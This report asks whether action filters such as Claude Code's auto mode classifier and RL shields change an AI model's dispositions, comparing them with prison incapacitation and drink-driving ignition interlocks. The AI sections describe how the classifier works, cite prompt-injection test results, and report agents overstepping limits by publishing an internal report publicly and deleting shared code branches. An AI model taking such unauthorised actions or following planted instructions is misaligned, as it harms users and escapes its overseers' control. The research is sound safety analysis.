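# Does Blocking an AI System's Harmful Actions Change What It Is Disposed to Do?

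## Action filters and what it means for a disposition to survive one

An action filter is a mechanism outside an AI model that checks each action the model proposes and blocks or replaces the harmful ones. Developers use these filters where an AI system can act as well as produce text, for example by running commands on a computer, steering a robot, or opening a valve. A working filter prevents the harmful action, but whether it also changes what the system tends to attempt is a separate question. This matters most when someone removes the filter, when the filter misses something, or when the same model is used without one. Criminologists study a similar question about people under the name incapacitation, which means preventing crime by making it physically impossible for a person to offend, as a prison does.

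An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable. During deployment, people use the trained model, and in most products its weights no longer change. The weights encode a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each possible action a in each situation s.

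### From proposal to outcome

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, which consists of a language model that issues commands and a program that carries them out. In August 2026 Anthropic made an action filter called auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, and its next move was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

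At first such a command is only a proposed action, a line of text from the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens next. The surrounding program checks the command against its rules for routine operations, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, and runs it immediately if it matches. No such rule covers an upload to an outside site, so that command goes to a classifier, a second model that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to persuade it to make a bad decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about anything it flagged. If the classifier allows the command, the proposed action becomes an executed action. Otherwise the agent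 receives a refusal with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program consults the user. In the case of the report, the filter refused and asked the user what to do.

Other filters substitute their own action. Reinforcement learning researchers call an action filter a shield, following *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). One of the paper's examples is a controller for a 100-litre water tank. Once the inflow valve is open, it has to stay open for three seconds and can let in two litres a second, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the controller chooses "open" at 95 litres, the shield can send "close" to the valve instead.

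A filter can also act before the system chooses. Action masking sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the resulting policy as

π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) × S(s, a) / Z

where S(s, a) is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, and Z is the total probability that the original policy gave to the safe actions. Suppose a policy gives 0.6 to asking the user, 0.3 to trying the internal drive again and 0.1 to publishing the report. With publishing forbidden, Z is 0.9, and the two remaining probabilities rise to about 0.67 and 0.33. The original π is still there on the right-hand side, with its 0.1 for publishing, and anyone who takes S away gets it back.

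### The packed glass

That 0.1 is an example of a disposition, which is what a system would tend to do in a given situation if nothing stopped it. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to state such conditions. On the simplest account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. A fragile glass in good packing is a problem for this account. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston (1992) explains that when a glass cup shatters, a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way. Packing that holds the cup in shape stops this process before many bonds give way. The cup would survive a knock, but Johnston maintains that it is "still fragile" and that the packing masks its fragility. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, calls this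 kind of interference an antidote, after the medicine that leaves a poison unchanged but changes the conditions in which it acts.

A fink, a term from the philosopher C. B. Martin, removes the disposition itself. Martin imagined a device on a live electric wire that detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire dead. No current flows, just as no glass breaks in the packing, but here the wire has stopped being live. Bird's irascible man stays irascible if he keeps quiet when someone provokes him, but if he instead takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, he is no longer irascible.

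An action filter on a finished model resembles the cup's packing. It sits outside the model and blocks actions after the model proposes them but before they are executed. The blocked proposals in its log correspond to the first few broken bonds in the cup. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) defends the principle that exact internal duplicates, subject to the same laws of nature, are disposed alike. Lewis applies it to a glass watched by a sorcerer who will cast a protective spell the instant anyone strikes it. An identical glass without a sorcerer is fragile, so the sorcerer's glass is fragile too. Two copies of the same weights, one with a filter and one without, are duplicates in the same sense, so the principle implies that they are disposed alike.

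According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen disagree. They hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Bird objects that nobody can list every possible antidote to write its absence into such a description. The disagreement has little practical effect for an action filter, because the filter is one known device and both sides expect the same thing to happen when it is removed. Both sides can accept defining a disposition by what the system would do "if nothing stopped it". "Masking" is also the name of the machine-learning technique that sets probabilities to zero, and from here on this report uses the word only in that sense.

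### Attempts, blocks and harm

Two measurements can settle whether a disposition has survived. One is the attempt rate with the filter on: how often the system proposes harmful actions, whether or not the filter blocks them. The other is the harm rate with the filter off, which an investigator would measure somewhere safe, such as a simulated computer. The figure that people usually see is neither of these. It is the harm that gets through the filter, and it follows from a simple relation:

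executed harm = attempt rate × (1 − share caught)

In an early test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent. Suppose an agent behind a filter with that miss rate proposes something harmful in 100 of every 10,000 steps. The filter blocks 83 of those actions, and the agent carries out the other 17. An unfiltered agent that proposes something harmful in only 17 of every 10,000 steps does harm just as often, although the first agent makes nearly six times as many attempts. If the first agent lost its filter and kept making attempts at the same rate, it would do nearly six times as much damage.

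One of Anthropic's experiments shows how much executed harm can change while the proposed actions stay the same. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review an agent's commands during a coding session, and at one point in each session it replaced the real command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 143 of these commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same ones. Had the commands been real, 910 would have run under human review and 116 under the automatic filter, an almost eightfold difference that did not come from the model.

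Comparing an agent's results with and without a filter is more informative than looking at the filtered results alone. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, in which planted text tried to turn an agent against its user. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83 percent succeeded when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. If the model attempted the same things in both conditions, the reviewer stopped about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded without a filter and none succeeded with one. The ranking of the two companies deserves some caution, because Anthropic commissioned and paid for the test and the attackers had tuned their texts on an older Claude model. The comparison within each company is more informative.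 Much of OpenAI's protection came from its filter, while Anthropic's filter had very little left to stop.

Neither measurement is easy to make. Counting refusals is a poor way to measure how often a system attempts harmful actions, because filters also block harmless ones. In Anthropic's early test, the filter blocked 0.4 percent of harmless commands. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a session with 26 harmless commands has about a 10 percent chance of at least one refusal. About 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a refusal, which in principle could happen even if the agent attempted nothing harmful. Refusal counts also omit every harmful attempt that the filter missed. Under action masking, the system cannot choose a forbidden action, so there are no attempts to count, and the investigator has to read the probabilities from before masking or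 switch the masking off.

The attempt rate is the average probability that the policy assigns to harmful actions across the situations the system meets, so it depends on those situations as well as on the policy. A filter changes the situations, because an agent that has just been refused has the refusal in its context. It may then ask the user, give up, or try another route to the same end. The attempt rate with the filter on can therefore differ from the harm rate with it off even when the weights are the same, so a careful study should measure both.

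### Preferences and behaviour

People often ask the stronger question of whether a blocked system still *wants* to do the harmful thing. Researchers do speak of learned preferences in language models, which in a modest sense means stable tendencies to choose one thing over another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the phrase this way in *AI Revealed Preferences* and leave aside whether models are conscious. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model start the one it picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and they tended to avoid questions where an answer risked causing harm.

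"Preference" can also mean a goal that moves a system to act in many different settings, but the evidence that AI systems have preferences in this sense is weaker. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted rankings that predicted about 94 percent of further choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome over the work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The models were able to produce better work, since what they wrote after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 percent of its comparisons. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*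 (2026) also reports large inconsistencies in the choices themselves and warns that results may depend on the form of the question.

An agent can attempt something harmful without having a preference for harm in either sense. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might propose a dangerous action: too much initiative, an honest mistake about what the action will affect, planted instructions, and a goal of the model's own, which the company says it does not currently see in practice. One agent, probably trying to help, responded to a request to "clean up old branches" by issuing a command to delete the shared remote copies of the code. The cautious claim is therefore about behaviour, namely that a policy proposes a certain action with a certain frequency in situations of a certain kind. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do rather than what they know, takes the same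 approach. It gives a model a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which would complete the task, and records which one the model uses.

### Three cases to compare

Whether blocking changes this kind of tendency depends largely on what, if anything, the block feeds back into the weights.

When a deployed model with fixed weights runs behind a filter, blocking an action changes what happens in the world, and perhaps the text in the model's context, but not the weights. Alshiekh and colleagues say a big advantage of placing a shield after the agent is that it works even if the policy has stopped learning. They add that the agent "does not even need to know that it is shielded". The model's disposition survives the filter, much as a glass wrapped in packing stays fragile.

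In silent blocking, the filter replaces a harmful action with a safe one during training, and the algorithm credits the safe action's reward to the harmful action the system proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that unsafe choices can then form part of the best policy the system finds, because the filter, which they call a shield, will always block them.

When blocked attempts are penalized, the filter still prevents the harm, but the algorithm also receives a negative reward for proposing the action, and its weights shift to make that proposal less likely. The penalty therefore changes the disposition itself, though gradually, and its designers intend the change to last. How completely this works is an empirical question. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy, and they keep the shield on after training with a penalty, as they do after silent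 blocking.

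## Imprisonment as restraint, and what offenders do after release

Most prisoners are eventually released, and researchers in several countries have tracked what they do next. These studies are a large body of evidence on whether a disposition survives being blocked for a long time, although prison also affects people in many other ways.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished between preventing a person's future crimes by "curing him of the will" to commit them and by "depriving him of the power". The first is rehabilitation, a lasting change in the person that makes offending less likely. The second is incapacitation, which Binder and Notterman (2017), in *Penal Incapacitation*, credit Bentham with first identifying as a function of punishment. Punishment can also prevent crime through fear. Criminologists call this general deterrence when punishment frightens onlookers, and specific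 deterrence when a punished person offends less for fear of being punished again.

How offenders behave after release depends on which of these effects imprisonment had. Incapacitation ends at release. Specific deterrence lasts as long as the person expects to be caught and wants to avoid it, while a rehabilitated person offends less even when nobody is watching.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, quoted by Binder and Notterman, argued that incapacitation "works by definition" because it depends on physical restraint and requires no assumptions about human nature. But he added three conditions: some offenders must be repeaters, new recruits must not immediately replace those in prison, and prison must not increase later offending enough to offset the crimes it prevented. The last condition concerns offenders' dispositions and cannot be settled by definition.

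### A model in which restraint changes nobody

In 1973 Avi-Itzhak and Shinnar published a mathematical model of how much crime prison prevents through restraint alone. Shinnar and Shinnar (1975), in *The Effects of the Criminal Justice System on the Control of Crime*, simplified it for policymakers. The model has four quantities:

- λ is the number of crimes an offender commits per year while free.
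- q is the probability that a crime leads to a conviction.
- J is the probability that a conviction leads to prison.
- S is the average time in years that the offender then actually spends inside.

A free offender goes to prison λqJ times a year on average, and so has 1/(λqJ) years of freedom before each stay. A full cycle consists of that period of freedom followed by S years in prison. The share of the cycle that the offender spends free is

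(1/λqJ) / (1/λqJ + S) = 1 / (1 + λqJS)

The model assumes that crimes happen only during the free part, so this is also the share of potential crime that remains.

An offender might commit ten crimes a year when free (λ = 10), with a 5 percent chance of conviction for each crime (q = 0.05), a 50 percent chance of prison after a conviction (J = 0.5) and an average stay of two years (S = 2). Then λqJ is 0.25, or one prison stay for every four years of freedom. The offender is free for four years out of every six, so two thirds of the potential crime remains. Averaged over time in and out of prison, the rate falls from 10 crimes a year to about 6.7, but it is still 10 while the offender is free.

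Shinnar and Shinnar used the model to ask how much of New York's rise in crime could have come from weaker restraint. They calculated that the average time served per violent crime (qJS) fell from 0.35 years in 1960 to 0.06 years in 1970. For an offender with a λ of 10, the formula gives a remaining share of 22 percent in 1960 and 62 percent in 1970. At the 1970 level, the same person would have committed nearly three times as many crimes over a career, with no change in their inclination to commit them.

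This result depends on λ, which applies only while the offender is free, being the same after a prison stay as before. λ corresponds to an AI system's harm rate with the filter off, and Shinnar and Shinnar assumed that restraint doesn't change it, though they wrote that "we neither claim that this is correct nor do we ourselves believe it". They wanted a cautious estimate. If prison also deters or reforms people, it prevents more crime than the formula predicts, so the formula gives a lower bound. The bound fails if prison increases offending by more than deterrence and rehabilitation reduce it. They knew of no good evidence that it does, and called for more research.

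λ is difficult to measure because the same person cannot be in prison and in society at the same time (Bhati, 2007, *Crimes Averted by Incapacitation*). Early researchers asked prisoners how many crimes they had committed before their arrest. Some of this work implied that a year in prison prevented almost 200 felonies, according to the criminologist Bushway in *Incapacitation*. A few prisoners who reported enormous numbers of crimes raised the average, and the questions covered the months just before prison, when offending is probably at its peak. Later studies of this type produced estimates of 15 to 20 serious crimes a year. A more direct method is to release people for reasons unrelated to their behaviour and count the crimes they commit.

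### The Italian pardons

Italy did this on a large scale in 2006. Its prisons were badly overcrowded, so on 31 July parliament took three years off the sentences of most people whose crimes dated from before 2 May. The law excluded mafia crimes, terrorism, serious sexual offences and a few others. Eligible prisoners with less than three years left to serve could leave at once, and the prison population fell almost immediately from 60,710 to 38,847. Nobody had judged the released prisoners to be reformed, and nobody supervised them afterwards.

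Buonanno and Raphael (2013), in *Incarceration and Incapacitation*, compared the sudden drop in the number of prisoners with the change in recorded crime. In their simplest calculation, the number of prisoners fell by about 42 per 100,000 residents and monthly crime rose by about 51 per 100,000. Each released prisoner accounted for about 1.2 additional crimes a month, or 14 a year. Estimates that adjusted for seasons and yearly trends were as high as 18 a year. Theft made up 70 to 90 percent of the increase in crime.

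Crime then fell again as the prisons refilled. Buonanno and Raphael estimated that each additional year in prison during this period prevented 22 to 46 crimes, a larger effect than they found for the release. Most of the people now entering prison had not been pardoned. They were probably younger than the released prisoners, whose average age was nearly 39, and probably committed crimes more often.

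The jump in September 2006 is strong evidence that imprisonment had not removed the group's overall disposition to steal. It does not show that the disposition was unchanged, because Buonanno and Raphael measured crime after the release but not the same people's offending before prison, when their λ could have been higher or lower. The average also covers large differences between people. By December 2007, 5,529 of the 27,010 people pardoned up to then, about one in five, were back in custody. Some of the others must have offended without being caught, but many may have stopped.

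The 2006 pardon was the latest of many. Barbarino and Mastrobuoni (2013), in *The Incapacitation Effect of Incarceration*, studied eight earlier pardons and amnesties between 1963 and 1990, some of which freed up to 35 percent of all prisoners. Each law applied nationwide but released different shares of prisoners in different regions, so they could compare regions within the same year and remove the effect of any nationwide change in how much people feared punishment. They found that a 10 percent increase in the prison population reduced crime by 1.7 to 3 percent, or about 22 crimes prevented for each year a person spent in prison.

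Barbarino and Mastrobuoni also mention an Italian study from the 1970s, led by the judge Girolamo Tartaglione, which found that 31.2 percent of pardoned prisoners reoffended, against 32.9 percent of those who had served their full term. If restraint gradually weakened a disposition to offend, one would expect those who had served their full term to reoffend less. The comparison is rough, because pardons in that period excluded repeat offenders and the study did not adjust statistically for such differences.

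### The threat that came with the pardon

The 2006 law included a condition that lets researchers study fear separately. A pardoned person who committed another crime within five years, and received more than two years for it, would also have to serve the rest of the old sentence. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, compared people who had the same original sentence but had entered prison at different times. Suppose one person entered a year before another, so that on the day of the pardon the first had one year left and the second had two. If each then committed a robbery that carries ten years, the first would face eleven years and the second twelve. The difference depended only on the date of entry, which was close to random.

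Among 20,950 released prisoners, 11.5 percent were back in prison on a new charge within seven months. The rate was 12.9 percent for people with less time left to serve than others on the same original sentence, and 10.2 percent for those with more. Each additional month left to serve reduced the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points.

Drago and colleagues acknowledge that a person with one more month remaining had also served one month less, so the lower reoffending could in principle come from less time in prison. They consider this unlikely because an American study by Kuziemko, which used a mass release in Georgia, found that longer stays reduced reoffending. If that was also true in Italy, the threat must have been strong enough to outweigh the effect of the shorter stay.

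Buonanno and Raphael used this result to correct their own. The average remaining sentence was 14.5 months, so the threat had lowered reoffending by about 2.3 percentage points, from roughly 14.6 percent to 12.3 percent in their figures. They calculated that without the threat, each released prisoner would have accounted for 17 to 21 crimes a year instead of 14 to 18.

People with similar histories of restraint behaved differently after release depending on what they stood to lose. Unlike physical confinement, the threat of that loss worked by giving them a reason not to offend when they were able to.

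### Dutch habitual offenders

A 2001 Dutch law allowed courts to sentence prolific offenders to terms about ten times longer than usual. Most of these offenders committed minor property crimes. They had 31 previous convictions on average, and courts used the law only after treatment had failed. *Preventing crime through selective incapacitation* (Vollaard, 2013) compared 31 cities that used the law differently and found that it reduced theft by 25 percent. The comparison is informative because, according to an earlier version of the study, the cities' decisions about when to start applying the law and how often to apply it did not follow local crime trends.

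According to Bushway, the estimate implies that each year in prison prevented more than 50 reported crimes. That is far from typical. In *The Incapacitation Effect of First-Time Imprisonment*, Wermink and colleagues (2013) matched first-time Dutch prisoners with similar people who stayed free and found that a year in prison prevented only 2.0 to 2.5 recorded offences. The economist Emily Owens studied a Maryland rule change that shortened the sentences of some people aged 23 to 25. Bushway reports her estimate that they each committed 1.5 serious crimes a year during the time they would otherwise have been in prison.

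These differences come largely from λ, which the simple model treats as the same for everyone. Restraint prevents more crimes when the person held would have committed more. Vollaard accordingly found smaller benefits in cities that applied the law more widely. People who would commit many crimes are also hard to identify in advance. The Niskanen Center's *We can't incarcerate our way out of crime* notes that about 5 percent of people who are ever arrested account for about half of all arrests, but who they are becomes clear only after their criminal careers have run their course.

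The fall in theft does not show what the Dutch offenders did after release, and the evidence on that is weak. The later form of the habitual-offender measure combined up to two years of detention with treatment. WODC, the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, reported in 2012 that the measure reduced reoffending by a small to medium amount. Tollenaar, van der Laan and van der Heijden (2014), in *Effectiveness of a prolonged incarceration and rehabilitation measure for high-frequency offenders*, cautioned that they could not separate the effects of treatment, imprisonment and better living conditions, so the study could not isolate the effect of restraint. Three years later Tollenaar and colleagues published a correction saying that data-processing errors had affected all the results that relied on matching offenders with a comparison group.

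### Why reoffending rates mislead

Higher reoffending rates after prison do not by themselves show that prison makes people worse. *Recidive en Effectiviteit* (2022), a factsheet from NSCR, the Dutch institute for research on crime and law enforcement, reports that 47 percent of adults in the Netherlands reoffend after detention. The figure is 28 percent after community service and 35 percent after a suspended sentence with supervision.

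However, courts send people to prison who have committed more serious crimes or have longer records, and such people are more likely to reoffend whatever the court does. Suppose there are only two kinds of offender, high-risk and low-risk, and 60 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second reoffend regardless of their sentence. If 67.5 percent of prisoners but only 20 percent of people on community service are high-risk, the reoffending rates will be exactly 47 and 28 percent, and the whole gap will come from how the courts chose whom to imprison.

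Comparing the same people before and after prison has the opposite bias. People tend to enter prison after a period of unusually frequent offending, so their offending would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. They are also older when they come out. A researcher who counts arrests before and after could easily credit prison with a drop that would have happened without it.

The results also depend on when a study starts counting crimes. Many criminologists have counted from release, which leaves out the crimes that prison prevented by confining the person. Counting from the date of sentence includes them, but combines the effect of confinement with any change in the person. A good study reports the time in prison and the time after release separately.

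### Evidence from randomly assigned judges

Some courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Some defendants therefore go to prison by chance, when a more lenient judge would have given them probation, a supervised sentence in the community.

Suppose strict judges imprison 60 of every 100 defendants and lenient judges imprison 40. Later, 52 of every 100 defendants with a strict judge reoffend, compared with 50 of every 100 with a lenient one. Defendants are assigned to judges at random, so the two groups are alike on average, and the two additional reoffenders must come from the 20 additional people imprisoned. For those people, prison raised the chance of reoffending by 2/20, or 10 percentage points. This calculation is valid only if strict judges affect later offending solely by sending more people to prison. It also doesn't measure the effect of prison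 on defendants whom every judge would imprison or every judge would release.

Two well-known studies of this kind, Michael Mueller-Smith's of Harris County, Texas, and Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues' of Norway, reached opposite conclusions about offending after release. Bushway reports that both found a modest reduction in crime while people were in prison. After release, the Texan defendants who had been locked up offended more than they would have on probation, while the Norwegians offended less. Bhuller and colleagues traced the Norwegian improvement to people who had been out of work before their sentence, who took part in more job training and went on to work more.

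The Texan result shows how Wilson's third condition can fail. If a year in prison prevents two crimes but raises a person's offending rate, λ, by half a crime a year for the following four years, the total number of crimes is the same as it would have been without prison.

Other natural experiments have also produced mixed results. Drago and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Shapiro of American federal prisoners just above and below a cut-off between security levels. Those sent to the harsher prisons were more likely to offend after release. Hjalmarsson, by contrast, found that young people in Washington State who just qualified for detention were less likely to be convicted again. Kuziemko found that longer prison stays in Georgia reduced reoffending, and that reoffending rose when the state abolished parole, which had allowed a board to release prisoners early.

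*Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 116 studies and concluded that custody has no effect on reoffending, or increases it slightly, compared with sentences served in the community. *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism* (Loeffler and Nagin, 2022) reviewed mainly studies with strong designs, such as those using randomly assigned judges. Most of these found little effect. Some found reductions, mainly in places that emphasized rehabilitation, and others found increases, mainly in places that did not.

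An average effect near zero could mean that prison changes hardly anyone, or that it improves some people and damages others about equally. The contrast between Texas and Norway suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

### What prison does besides restrain

The results differ partly because imprisonment varies from place to place. A prisoner may learn a trade, get treatment for an addiction, or come to dread going back, all of which should reduce later offending. But the same prisoner may also lose a job and a home, carry a stigma that puts off employers, and spend every day with other offenders.

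The length of the stay affects the balance. The Dutch criminologist Hilde Wermink writes on the NSCR website that three quarters of prison sentences in the Netherlands last six months or less, and two thirds last three months or less. She considers this too short for rehabilitation to achieve much but long enough for a person to lose income, housing and social support, so a short sentence may do most of the damage of a long one without the benefits.

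Some of these changes are in the person's surroundings. Binder and Notterman criticize the whole idea of incapacitation for neglecting the role of surroundings. Citing psychological research, they argue that people tend to blame a person's character for behaviour that owes more to the situation, and that many crimes come from dangerous situations rather than dangerous people. They also find it inconsistent to assume that offenders will reoffend wherever they are, yet will stop once they are in prison. They accept that a small group of offenders probably has stable dispositions. Their argument still affects how to interpret λ, because λ describes a person in certain surroundings. Someone who comes home to no job and no flat may offend more than before with the same character, because the situation is worse.

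Aging, by contrast, generally reduces offending, in prison or out of it. If aging alone cut a person's rate by 8 percent a year, ten crimes a year would become about 6.6 after five years. Someone who spent those five years in prison would come out offending about a third less, even if prison itself had no effect on their behavior.

Shinnar and Shinnar allowed for this in a simplified form. In their full model, λ stays constant during a criminal career, but the career itself ends at a random time, after T years on average. Some careers therefore end while the person is inside. With exponentially distributed careers and prison stays, the chance that a released prisoner resumes offending is T/(S + T), and the full formula for the share of crime that remains is

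1 / (1 + λqJS × T/(S + T))

With a ten-year career and the two-year stay from the earlier example, the chance that a prisoner resumes offending after release is 10/12. One released prisoner in six never offends again, even though prison has no influence on anybody in this model. About 71 percent of crime remains, instead of 67 percent, because some of the prison time is now served by people who would have stopped anyway. Without a comparison group, a person who stops offending after release is therefore not evidence that the sentence worked.

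### Restraint on its own

None of these studies isolates restraint, because every prison does more than restrain people. The evidence about restraint alone is therefore indirect, but most of it suggests that restraint does not change people's disposition to offend. Both the Texan and the Norwegian prisons kept people from offending while they were inside, but imprisonment increased later offending in Texas and reduced it in Norway, so being locked up cannot by itself explain both results. When researchers could suggest a cause for a change in later offending, it was something that accompanied the restraint, such as job training in Norway or the suspended sentence in Italy. When Italy suddenly released prisoners without a reform programme, crime rose within weeks.

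The most reasonable starting assumption is thus that restraint alone prevents crime while it lasts and leaves λ roughly where it would have been at that age, as in Avi-Itzhak and Shinnar's model. A claim that blocking has made someone less inclined to offend requires evidence that a further mechanism, such as fear, learning or a change in circumstances, was at work. Ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting when the driver has been drinking, allow a closer test because they block one act and leave most of the driver's life as it was. Prisoners are only partly comparable to an AI model, because the model does not grow older or lose its home.

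## Ignition interlocks and other devices that block one kind of act

An ignition interlock is a breath tester connected to a car's starter. Courts and licensing agencies require people caught drink-driving to use one, or offer them the option, usually for a fixed period. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* (Voas, 2014) reports that American offenders had more than 300,000 interlocks in their cars.

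An interlock resembles an action filter much more closely than a prison does, because the driver can still work, live at home, drink, and drive when sober. The device also logs every attempt to start the engine without a breath test and every test taken, including failures, which researchers call lockouts. A lockout is a proposed action that the filter blocked, so the log gives something close to an attempt rate during the restraint, which no prison can provide.

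In New South Wales, for example, a 2022 evaluation by Sara Rahman of BOCSAR, the state's crime statistics bureau, explains that the engine will not start at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.02 or more, compared with the ordinary legal limit of 0.05. Between 0.01 and 0.019, it starts after a warning. The device also requires further tests at random during the trip, since a driver could start sober and drink on the way. Models from the 1990s onwards require the driver to hum in a trained way while blowing, and they detect filtered air, which makes it harder to use a balloon or some other substitute for the driver's breath.

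### The first Maryland trial

Beck, Rauch and colleagues reported the first randomized trial in *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (1999). It covered 1,387 Maryland drivers who averaged about 3.6 earlier alcohol violations. All had lost their licences and then persuaded a medical board that they had recovered enough to drive. They were randomly assigned either to a licence that, for one year, was valid only for cars with an interlock, or to the usual conditions, which in most cases meant regular meetings with a probation monitor.

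During that year, 17 of the 698 drivers in the interlock group committed an alcohol violation (2.4 percent), against 46 of the 689 in the control group (6.7 percent), a reduction of 64 percent. In the second year, when drivers could remove the device, 3.5 percent of the interlock group and 2.6 percent of the control group committed a violation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These percentages cover only arrests, and Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a person drives drunk at least 200 times for each arrest. The percentages also reflect the whole programme, not the device alone. Only 57 percent of the interlock group simply had a device installed. Others signed a promise to drive no car without one, and 14 percent never met the conditions and stayed suspended. Beck and colleagues counted all of them in the interlock group because leaving some out would have undone the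 randomization.

The second-year comparison left out everyone who had offended in the first year, which made the two groups less comparable. Suppose each group began with 60 people who would offend sooner or later. In the control group, 46 of them offended in the first year, leaving 14. In the interlock group, only 17 did, leaving 43. If the device had changed nobody, the interlock group should have done considerably worse in the second year. It did only slightly worse, but the numbers are too small to show whether the device had a lasting effect.

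Over the two years together, 41 drivers in the interlock group offended, compared with 63 in the control group. If the interlock had only postponed offences, the first-year gap of 29 drivers should have closed once the devices came out, but it only shrank to 22. Beck and colleagues suggest that the first year after getting a licence back is especially risky for chronic offenders, and that the interlock restrained them until that year had passed.

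### The second Maryland trial

Several of the same researchers then ran a longer trial. In *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers*, Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010) followed 1,927 repeat offenders over the two years of the restriction and the two years after it. The interlock group's risk of a new violation was 36 percent lower than the control group's in the first period and 26 percent lower in the second. The researchers describe the study as the first to find significantly less reoffending after an interlock programme ended.

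They suggest that the drivers had unlearned a habit. Someone who often drives home drunk without being caught learns that it is safe. An interlock leaves the driver stranded after each failed test, and two years of this may have changed drivers' expectations where one year had not. The trial did not test this explanation. Rauch and colleagues also report that by this time the state had almost stopped enforcing the programme's rules. Drivers who disconnected the device or repeatedly failed tests faced no penalty, and at the end they received a letter of congratulation. Fear of the licensing agency is therefore unlikely to have caused the lasting effect, although lax enforcement may explain why the reduction during the programme was so much smaller than in the first trial.

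Both trials are consistent with a modest benefit that lasts after the interlock is removed, although their estimates point in opposite directions. For the period after removal, the first trial gave a relative risk of 1.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 2.46), meaning that the interlock group offended a third more often. The second gave 0.74 (0.58 to 1.00). The second trial divided later offences by the number of people originally assigned, including those who had already offended, and so avoided the bias in the first trial's second year.

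### Reviews and newer studies

Most other studies compared drivers who chose an interlock with drivers who kept a suspended licence. Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* summarizes a 2004 review by Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy of the first Maryland trial and ten non-randomized controlled studies. They concluded that interlocks reduced reoffending while installed, but found no evidence of an effect after the devices were removed.

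*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) added four more recent studies. In the nine earlier studies of drivers who had the device installed, the median relative risk of offending was 0.25 during use and 0.93 after removal. People who choose an interlock may differ from people who don't, but Elder and colleagues point out that a difference in character could not explain why the same drivers' offending rose sharply once the device was removed. They call interlocks a "temporary form of incapacitation".

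They also found that first-time offenders in Quebec with interlocks had about 3.6 times the crash risk of those with suspended licences, presumably because they were free to drive and so drove more. The two groups had about the same risk of a single-vehicle crash at night, the kind that most often involves alcohol.

Several later studies do find a lasting effect. *Long-term effectiveness of the alcohol ignition interlock programme* (2021) reports 54 percent less reoffending after the Dutch programme. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy combined studies of repeat offenders and found that the effect shrank by 38 percent after the interlock was removed, so more than half of it remained. BOCSAR describes an evaluation in Victoria, Australia, that found an 18 percent reduction after drivers got their full licences back.

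BOCSAR's own study compared first-time offenders in New South Wales on either side of a blood alcohol cut-off. Those at 0.15 or more had to get an interlock or accept a five-year driving ban, while those just below did not. Drivers at 0.149 and 0.151 are probably much alike, so a sudden difference in reoffending at the cut-off is good evidence of the programme's effect. Among drivers near the cut-off who took up the device, drink-driving fell by 86 percent during the interlock period, and BOCSAR concludes that a modest effect remained after removal. But the "after" period began on the date when the interlock should have come out, and some drivers still had the device then, because half had installed theirs more than 23 days late and the authorities had extended about 6 percent of the orders.

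Differences between programmes probably explain some of the disagreement. In New South Wales, drivers must see a doctor about their drinking before they start the programme, and they cannot finish it until they have gone six months without a positive test. These rules add medical advice and an incentive to the physical block. Drivers also learn from the device. In a survey by Transport for NSW, 66 percent of participants said the interlock made it easier to separate drinking from driving, and some said they had learned how long alcohol stays in the body.

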